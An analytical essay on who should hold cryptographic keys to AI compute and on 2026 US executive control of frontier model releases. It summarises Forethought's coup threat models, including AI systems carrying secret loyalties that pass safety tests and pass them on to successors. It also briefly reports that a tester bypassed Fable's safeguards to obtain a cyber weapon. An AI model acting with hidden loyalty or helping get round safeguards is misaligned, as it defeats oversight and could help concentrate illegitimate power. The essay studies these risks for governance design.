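# Should the holders of AI compute keys answer to voters or be insulated from them?

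## What an AI compute keyholder is and what would make one legitimate

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, often many thousands at a time. The processing power of these chips is called compute. An AI compute keyholder is a person or body that must give cryptographic approval before the chips will run a given amount of compute. Several published designs give these keys to a group, usually of governments, so that no member can start a very large computation alone. The designs describe the circuits and signatures in some detail, but mostly leave open who should hold the keys and whom the holders should answer to.

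Both answers have drawbacks. If elected politicians can replace the keyholders at will, a government with a majority can take over the body whose job is to check it. This is one form of capture, meaning control of a deciding body by an interest it exists to check. Insulation, meaning rules that keep politicians from directing, punishing or replacing the deciders, prevents this. But it also leaves a handful of officials with a veto over a general-purpose technology, and people who live with their decisions can fairly question their right to that power.

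### Why anyone would split control

The main argument concerns seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from the fact that dictators need other people. They need soldiers to obey, civil servants to administer and a workforce to keep producing, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that do the same work would make their cooperation unnecessary.

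Forethought describes three ways this could go wrong. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Developers could build systems with a secret loyalty, and these systems would pass their safety tests and build the same loyalty into the next generation. Or a few executives and officials could keep the strongest AI abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves. Forethought estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies at once by 2030 if AI systems come to match the human brain in efficiency. The argument for all three routes depends on the assumption that AI systems will outperform top human experts in those four fields.

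One of Forethought's scenarios is relevant to whether keyholders should answer to voters or be insulated from them, because the person who concentrates power in it is a popular, elected president. The president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch, tells them to put presidential directives first, and replaces the officials who might have objected. The press protests and some people resign, but the courts let it go ahead.

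A split key would restore some of the protection that human staff used to provide when they could refuse orders, because anyone who wanted to run a very large AI workforce for private ends would need signatures from people outside the plot. Forethought similarly recommends sharing frontier capabilities with several independent parties, ensuring that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and preferring safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. But a key controls only whether chips run, and the chips cannot distinguish a secretly loyal model from any other, so keyholders could unknowingly approve running one.

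Much of the engineering came from a different worry, that rival states will not restrain their AI programmes without proof that the others are doing so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The uses it lists include requiring several states to approve large new training runs.

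### What happens inside the chip

A compute licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip checks before it runs a stated amount of computing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked one out at the level of circuits:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, and its essential functions stay blocked.
2. It generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes the number to the authoriser.
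3. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The result is a licence that fits this number and no other.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
5. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents a licence from being reused, because an old licence will not match a new number. Petrie would repeat the circuit thousands of times across each chip, with each copy guarding a small but necessary function, such as addition or data routing. A thief would then have to defeat most of the copies without breaking the chip. Ten thousand copies would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

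Petrie's design uses licences that expire, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The chip stops unless its licence is renewed, so a keyholder who wants to block a computation need not vote, give a reason or even turn up. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that chips can keep running through a network failure, and notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips for good. He also recommends a quorum of independent signers, but for security, since the thief of a single key could sign licences without limit. He does not cover how the signers should decide.

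In other designs, the keyholders sign other things. Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, stay close to the licence. They give each chip a finite budget of operations, and its user must apply for more when the budget runs out. They call this a pause button and name forged licences as a key risk. In Belfield (2025), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the signatures start a particular frontier training run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have the group sign updates to the rules that the chips enforce, and chips lock unless they receive an update about every three months. Each update can also change the list of signers and the number of votes required, so the keyholders could change their own membership.

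The choice of signature scheme matters politically because it determines whether a licence shows which keyholders approved it. A chip could store nine public keys and count valid signatures, which would make the approvers identifiable. Alternatively, nine people could share one key so that any five can produce a single signature, but in the usual versions of this technique nobody can tell from the signature which five took part. Neither method distinguishes a keyholder who refused to sign from one who was too ill to sign.

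### How far the hardware had got by 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness. Control of training runs by several keyholders got the lowest grade, "speculative", and Ansari reported no existing prototype. Off-switches built into chips were one step higher, graded as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. For shared control, Ansari lists key management and the delay that approval adds among the unsolved problems. Better chips will not settle the other two problems on the list, which are what to do when a signer does not respond and how to choose the signers.

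Some parts do exist. H100 chips already count their operations and can prove their identity to a distant server. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports a demonstration that estimated an H100's location from a signal's round-trip time, with no change to the hardware.

American legislation has also gone no further than location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to be able to tell whether the chips have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic on-site audits as one acceptable method. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible",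 but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nobody in this dispute is proposing to require a licence to compute. CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

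No working keyholder body for AI compute is publicly known. Some designs have been written, including one in which nine governments share the keys to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). So evidence about how keyholders would behave has to come from institutions that hold other kinds of power.

### Thresholds and blocking minorities

Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n keyholders can together approve. The smallest group that can prevent approval, called the blocking minority, has n − k + 1 members, because its refusal leaves only k − 1 to sign. A 5-of-9 threshold requires five keyholders to approve and five to block, while a 7-of-9 threshold requires seven to approve and three to block. Each extra signature required for approval therefore reduces the blocking minority by one.

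Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say a state needs n − k votes for a veto, but it needs n − k + 1. Under a 7 of 9 rule, a state with two votes could not block a decision, because the other seven votes are enough to pass it.

Keyholders can wrongly approve a dangerous or illegitimate computation, or wrongly refuse one that should have gone ahead. A hypothetical example shows how the threshold trades one kind of failure against the other. Suppose each of nine keyholders independently gets any given decision wrong one time in ten, whether through error, bribery or pressure.

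| Threshold | Needed to approve | Needed to block | Chance that a bad run is approved | Chance that a good run is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 | 61% | 1 in a billion |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 61% |

Raising the approval threshold from 5 of 9 keyholders to 7 of 9 makes wrongful approval about 300 times rarer and wrongful refusal about 60 times more common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. Someone who fears an irreversible coup will accept the loss of a lot of research to avoid one, but someone who expects the same computers to find medicines will not.

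This example relies mostly on the keyholders being independent. If one government appoints five of the nine, or one election replaces five of them together, a 5 of 9 rule amounts to a single decision. Aarne and Petrie note in a footnote that a state's votes could be split among several representatives who are free to disagree, but that the state would probably force them to vote as a bloc. So what matters is how many separate sources of control there are, and the way a body appoints and dismisses its members can undo whatever protection the cryptography provides.

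A blocking minority's power also depends on what happens when the deciders cannot agree. When a licence expires, the chips stop, so if all nine must sign a renewal, the most cautious of them can prevent it. When the deciders cannot agree on a new restriction, the old rules stay in force. Aarne and Petrie observe that if every approver must sign a restriction, the most risk-tolerant one sets the limit for everybody.

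Every chip would lock if the current rules expired without a signed replacement or extension, so Aarne and Petrie worry that one party could withhold its signature to extract concessions. An approver that had secretly unlocked its own chips could even shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the existing rules while talks continue. But a state could then publicly agree to a stricter rule and quietly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a permanent baseline, which they compare to a bill of rights, under which small clusters of chips and workloads already approved as safe could always run. This would make a wrongful refusal much less harmful, but they consider it technically very hard to build because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in a permanent rule.

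### Three standards of legitimacy

A threshold can make abuse difficult without giving anyone a reason to accept the result. The usual terms for such reasons come from debates about the European Union, where distant bodies also bind people who never elected them directly. In his 1999 book *Governing in Europe*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "government by the people" (input legitimacy) from "government for the people" (output legitimacy). Input legitimacy means that those affected accept decisions because they had a say. Output legitimacy means that they accept decisions because the results serve people well, so it can support a court or an expert agency that nobody elects.

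Scharpf himself made the main objection to relying on input legitimacy. A majority vote gives the losers a reason to obey only if they regard the majority as part of the same people, and he doubted that Europeans felt enough like one people for majority rule at the European level. The political theorist Richard Bellamy criticized output legitimacy on different grounds in a 2010 article. People disagree about what counts as a good result, he argued, and without party competition and majority votes there is no fair way to settle whose idea of the public good an expert body should follow.

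Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, added a third standard, throughput legitimacy, in a 2013 article in *Political Studies*. It judges the process between the public's demands and the final decision by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. In her account, input and output can partly compensate for each other, so good results may excuse a thin mandate. A fair process cannot make up for bad policy or a missing mandate, but a corrupt or incompetent one can discredit even a body with good policies and a mandate. Jens Steffek criticized the standard in 2019, arguing that talk of good procedure can give unelected bodies a democratic respectability they have not earned.

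Under a 7 of 9 rule, three keyholders can refuse a licence that the other six want to grant. Their refusal looks weak on input legitimacy, because a minority has overruled a majority. The three could defend it in two ways. The public may have agreed in advance that some decisions need more than a majority, as it does when it adopts a constitution that is hard to amend. Or the run may affect people whom the six do not represent. Aarne and Petrie outline this second defence when they suggest that a universal veto could be desirable because AI development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders. But their stakeholders are mainly powerful states, and a state's consent is a poor substitute for its people's consent when the government does not answer to them.

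The output standard is hard to apply to a veto because nobody can observe the disaster the three prevented if they were right, or the benefit they blocked if they were wrong. Only approved runs leave results to inspect, so a keyholder who cares about reputation has a reason to refuse too often. In a 1988 article on German federalism and the European Community, Scharpf described another way vetoes can affect results, which he called the joint-decision trap. When a joint policy stays in force until nearly all the member governments agree to change it, those who profit from it can keep it going long after it has stopped working. Keyholders who sign updates to a rulebook could fall into the same trap.

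A veto holder has the best chance of meeting Schmidt's throughput standard, which concerns how decisions are made. The three holders could publish their reasons, declare their interests, hear the applicant and submit to an appeal. An expiring licence doesn't require any of this, because they can refuse by simply letting it lapse. A body that wanted to meet the standard would have to add a duty to answer by a deadline, then decide how much it could explain without exposing commercial or military secrets.

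### The case for voters and the case for insulation

People who want keyholders to answer to an electorate can start from the same fear of concentrated power that motivates the keys. Under a 7 of 9 rule, seven people can approve any computation, which gives a small group control over very capable AI. If they collude, or grow too close to the companies that apply to them, the public needs a way to remove them. How much risk to accept for how much benefit is also a question of values, which expertise does not settle, and a chip engineer's values have no special standing. Wrongful refusals harm the public too, by delaying treatments and preventing other work, and an electorate could respond by dismissing the keyholders responsible.

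The argument for insulating keyholders is that they can do little to check a leader who can dismiss them. Forethought considers heads of state among the most likely coup leaders. A president who could replace keyholders could quickly get the necessary signatures, and would claim to be carrying out the voters' wishes. Elections also correct mistakes only after they happen. That works for a wrongful refusal, which the next government can usually reverse after some delay, but much less well for a wrongful approval if the approved computation helps someone avoid the next election. And no single electorate includes everyone a frontier system might harm.

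The two sides can accept the same facts and still disagree about which failure is more likely, a government that forces the keyholders to do what it wants or keyholders whom no one can hold to account, and about how far each could be undone. Insulation offers a real advantage against a sudden seizure of power, but much less against a slow failure in which protected officials serve themselves or their friends for years. Intermediate positions include for-cause protection, under which a government may dismiss an official only for stated faults such as neglect of duty.

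### Four questions for any such body

Institutions with other kinds of power have had to make this choice, and the same four questions apply to each of them.

*Who appoints the deciders, and who can remove them?* The answer shows how many people or institutions independently control the votes, which may be fewer than the number of votes. Grounds for removal, length of term and the timing of vacancies matter as much as who makes the appointments, since a president who fills one seat a year takes longer to capture a board than one who fills every seat at once.

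*What happens when keyholders disagree?* A deadlock still produces a result, and whoever prefers that result has less reason to compromise. If keyholders deadlock, computing might halt, the old rules might stay in force, a permitted minimum might continue, or somebody else might decide.

Publishing each keyholder's vote by name lets the public judge the keyholders, but it also lets a government or a briber see how each one voted. Disclosure can instead be limited, for instance to a court or a legislative committee, and may be delayed for some years.

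*How did the public consent?* Voters may have approved the arrangement in a referendum, their representatives may have passed a statute or ratified a treaty, or an executive may have set up the arrangement alone. It also matters whether anyone asked the public about the power the body now uses, and whether the public can still withdraw its consent.

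## US executive control over the release of frontier models in 2026

No government holds cryptographic keys to AI chips, but in 2026 the US executive branch began to decide when companies could release their most capable models. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and officials used an executive order, an export control letter and requests to companies. Because these officials all worked for an elected president, the US is the closest existing example of AI decision-makers who answer to voters, although they do so only through the president.

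The American officials were only partly comparable to keyholders because they intervened later. A keyholder would approve a computation before the chips run. The officials intervened when a finished model was about to reach customers or had already reached them, and by then the developer could be using it in-house.

### The June executive order

In April, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity, which could help attackers as well as defenders. The White House prepared an order on testing such models, but on 21 May President Donald Trump declined to sign it. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version that gives the government at most 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

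Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in four stages:

1. Several departments, along with the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
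3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as by helping someone design a pathogen, would not qualify on that ground.

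Trump issued the order under his general authority as president and cited no statute. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that he could not have imposed mandatory licensing this way, because courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. The order states that it does not create such a scheme. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that objects to the NSA director's decision cannot sue under the order.

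Commentators disagreed about whether the order Trump had signed was voluntary in practice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* accepted the disclaimer that it was and called this a shortcoming, but praised the plan for an official test, which any mandatory system would need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a preapproval system that was voluntary only on paper. There were two cases the post could cite when it was published on 26 June.

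### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

In a letter on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public days before. The department allowed 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. They became available again on 1 July, nineteen days later.

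The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

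Export controls fit Anthropic's models poorly. Customers use the models over the internet, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also objects that the department itself has said merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The department could have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

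Anthropic had few ways to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the regulations, exempts decisions made under it from most of the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But a judge could easily have taken longer than nineteen days to decide, and Anthropic would have been without its best products in the meantime.

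The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow workaround that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

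Some critics suspect that the export letter was retaliation. The Pentagon had been trying for months to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the letter as part of the feud. Two facts count against this. Amazon, the informant, had money to lose if Anthropic suffered, and within two weeks the administration had also delayed a model from Anthropic's main rival. The government has not published the demonstration, which would settle the matter.

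On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted these partners. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, the administration reportedly cleared the model for general release.

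This time the government used no legal power. OpenAI had formally agreed to the delay, so there was no decision to appeal. No official published a reason or a standard that the model had to meet, and the framework promised in the June order did not yet exist. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that, by Sacks's account, had refused a similar request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the letter to Anthropic is now an implicit threat behind every later request. The center is a liberal think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but its argument does not depend on his motives, because a company that knows the government can withdraw its product in 90 minutes has good reason to agree to a short delay.

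### A framework that few people have read

Officials completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. They would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Some of its contents had leaked by 4 August. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government would keep models in high-security environments during the 30-day review, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and no single office would run the review. Involving several offices may catch technical mistakes, but it adds little protection against capture because the officials all answer to the same president.

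The White House briefed selected companies on the AI review framework but did not tell the others what it contained. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the selected companies were mostly large developers and that the preview largely left out developers who publish their models openly. A company that knows the rules can plan a release around them, so secrecy gives the firms that are already ahead another advantage.

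Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, sued several federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The suit first produced 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026) wrote contained very little in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September the two sides reached an agreement about the remaining documents. At the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld all 30 records, citing national security.

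Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can examine records the executive has withheld and order their release. But courts usually defer to the executive on national security. A victory for Protect Democracy would make the rules public but would not give developers a right to contest decisions made under them.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two pieces are not independent sources, but these gaps are a matter of record, whatever one thinks of his conclusions.

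### The commitment of 29 September

While the framework stayed secret, the administration made a second arrangement in public. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, and Trump posted the text the same day. The companies promised to keep strong internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to check those controls, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

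The commitment has no statutory basis and no means of enforcement. It moves routine checking into the companies, whose directors answer to shareholders. An auditor might well find a dangerous flaw, but the companies have not promised to hold back a model if that happens. A company can stop a release by itself, as OpenAI had done the day before, when it halted a new model over safety concerns.

The text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but Congress was not close to doing so. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, called consensus "elusive" and said that advances in the technology had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would never stifle AI, but did not mention that his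 administration had restricted three models in June.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration has made its case mostly piecemeal. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents AI as a way to strengthen American cyber defences and says that the country must keep its lead. A formal licensing agency would probably take months to review each model, and Trump believes any such delay would help China. A 30-day review followed by a quick private decision would delay developers much less.

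In an emergency, an executive also has a clear advantage over a legislature or a committee of nine keyholders because it can act the same afternoon. If Sacks was right about Fable, anyone with an account could have obtained a cyber weapon while officials drafted a rule and invited comments on it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the June action may have been legitimate.

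There are plausible reasons for secrecy too. A published hacking test would show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies also hand over trade secrets for the review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* criticizes the process but starts by granting that governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses before release, and that doing the same with AI is reasonable.

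These reasons justify hiding the test questions and the companies' secrets. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, how partners qualify for early access and what a company can do if it disagrees. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell candidates what counts as failing. The administration has not publicly explained why the rules of the process need the same secrecy as the test.

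The need for speed also justifies a temporary power better than a permanent one. Officials may have needed to act within hours on 12 June, but they then had nineteen days to publish their reasons or put the evidence before a judge.

### How the practice fares on legitimacy

Trump's election gives the practice some input legitimacy, and voters know who is responsible, which they might not if nine experts shared the decision. But Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order because it hindered innovation, so a vote for him in 2024 was hardly a vote for government control over releases. Polls that show support for AI regulation in general don't show support for this arrangement, because nobody asked the respondents about it. The Constitution also bars Trump from a third term, so voters can punish only his party. And the letter of 12 June was aimed at foreign nationals, who cannot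 vote in American elections.

Congress could also have supplied consent by passing a statute. Legislators would have had to specify who decides, on what grounds and for how long, and voters could have held them accountable for those choices. Instead, several senators had to write to the administration to ask what its framework contained.

Output legitimacy is hard to judge because so little evidence is public. The harm to customers is visible, because Anthropic's lost access to two models for nineteen days and most of OpenAI's waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6. RANE warned that such restrictions could also slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors, which is the harm Trump said he wanted to avoid. The benefits may have been large if officials used the time to close serious security holes, but officials have not shown that they did. In June, the administration also reportedly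 told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Those reports would have helped outsiders judge whether a restriction did more good than harm.

The practice does worst on throughput legitimacy. It was quick, and speed is part of what Schmidt means by efficacy. But it does poorly on openness, inclusiveness and accountability, because the rules are secret, only selected companies have read them and no independent body hears appeals. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules. If officials treat two similar models differently, outsiders cannot tell whether they had a good reason.

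That makes abuse easy to imagine and hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, suggests that an administration could name its own party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the opposition. It could also hold back one company's model and clear one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also warns that officials can ask for concessions because a company earns nothing from a model until the government clears it. They might first ask for safety information and later for changes to what the model may say. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, but under the present rules there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

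### Who else could hold the power

Several proposals would give control over model releases a basis in law. They differ on whether the government should be able to block a release at all, and on who could overrule the government's decision.

The Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would require developers to give the government access to their models but let them decide whether to release them. Under the executive's current practice, access is voluntary, but the government has still stopped models. The bill would make developers give the NSA a covered model for testing at least 21 days before putting it on the market, and they could ignore the NSA's guidance. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that refusing access could bring a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but that the bill sets no consequence for failing the test.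 The bill also has no procedure for disputes over test results.

Days before Anthropic received its letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording of that provision.

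The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily. The administration would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it, much as the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block some chip exports. The Center describes two bills from the summer, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

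| Arrangement | Who could stop a model | Who could review that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Practice since June 2026 | The executive, by export letter or informal request | Courts, on narrow grounds, if there is a formal order |
| Secure AI Act | Nobody on the basis of a test result | No procedure for disputed results |
| Amodei's June essay | The government, after an outside assessment | Safeguards against favouritism, without a named reviewer |
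| Anthropic's October bill | A court, at the government's request | The court rules before the block takes effect |
| Center for American Progress | The executive, for a limited time | Courts, and possibly Congress |

Large AI companies have also proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding. Such a body would be well insulated from politicians, but the companies it oversaw could capture it, because they would have designed it.

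The effect of the proposals that involve a court depends heavily on whether the model stays available while the judge decides. Under Anthropic's bill, it would stay available until the government had proved its case, but if officials may act first, it stays unavailable until the company wins. The Supreme Court faced a similar choice over film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It allowed a state to require approval of films before their release, but only if the censor quickly either approved a film or went to court, and had to prove there that the film was not protected speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

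A model that helps people break into hospitals or power stations could do much more damage in the week before a hearing than a bad film could, and once a developer has published a model's weights, no court can recall the copies. For such models, a short emergency block that lapses unless a judge extends it would keep most of the speed the administration wants. It would also force officials to give their reasons to a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss.

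## A proposed international AGI project: nine governments share the keys

Foreign governments, like American courts, are a check that a president cannot dismiss. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a plan for the United States and eight allies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and share control of it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and do it more cheaply. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought published it in January as unfinished work and expects many details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to work out who could overrule whom.

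The nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would not train very large models outside the project without its permission. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models. All other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

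Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of 1.9% each. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. The founders would also have two physical controls, a share in the key to the model's weights and kill switches for the data centres.

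### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself with 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), so the United States could block them but not pass them alone.

| Decision | What it requires | Can the US decide alone? | Can the US block alone? | Who else can block? |
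|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of the votes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Major | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No | Yes | Any four founders, or holders of more than a third of the votes |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | No | No | Any four founders |
| Running the data centres, if each kill switch works alone | No founder uses its switch | No | Yes | Any one founder |

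To reach two-thirds, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders have 15 in total, so without support from countries that joined later, it would need nearly all of their votes. Later members' votes could replace some of these, but five other founders would still have to agree.

A lot therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The ones listed in Forethought's draft treaty include choosing the company that builds the AI, constraining the values it is trained to have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. A member also needs the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Granting that approval is the decision a compute keyholder would make, but the list includes neither that nor changing the limit. Read literally, the draft lets the United States alone decide whether any other member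 may exceed the limit.

"Deploy" is also undefined, so an American majority could argue that using a finished model in-house, for instance to speed up AI research, does not count as deployment. The project would have to follow a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved, and a strict policy could limit the United States on both points. But the allies would have to get those limits into the policy at the start, because the United States could veto any later attempt to tighten it.

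The imbalance is deliberate. The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving the allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

### Shares that carry no votes

The United States could end up with more than 52% of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. If the project then counted each country's share of the votes that existed, the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It would reach exactly two-thirds once companies held 22% of the equity.

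The 10% reserved for countries in good standing might not carry votes either, since the draft promises influence over decisions only to members. The American share could then reach 52/67, or 77.6%. The United States might start with two-thirds of the votes, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and nobody would hold those votes until the first sale.

In the main proposal, the United States would still need five other founders for a major decision. The draft treaty omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. With votes rescaled in this way, the draft would let the United States choose the AI's values, release its weights and amend the treaty without any other founder's support.

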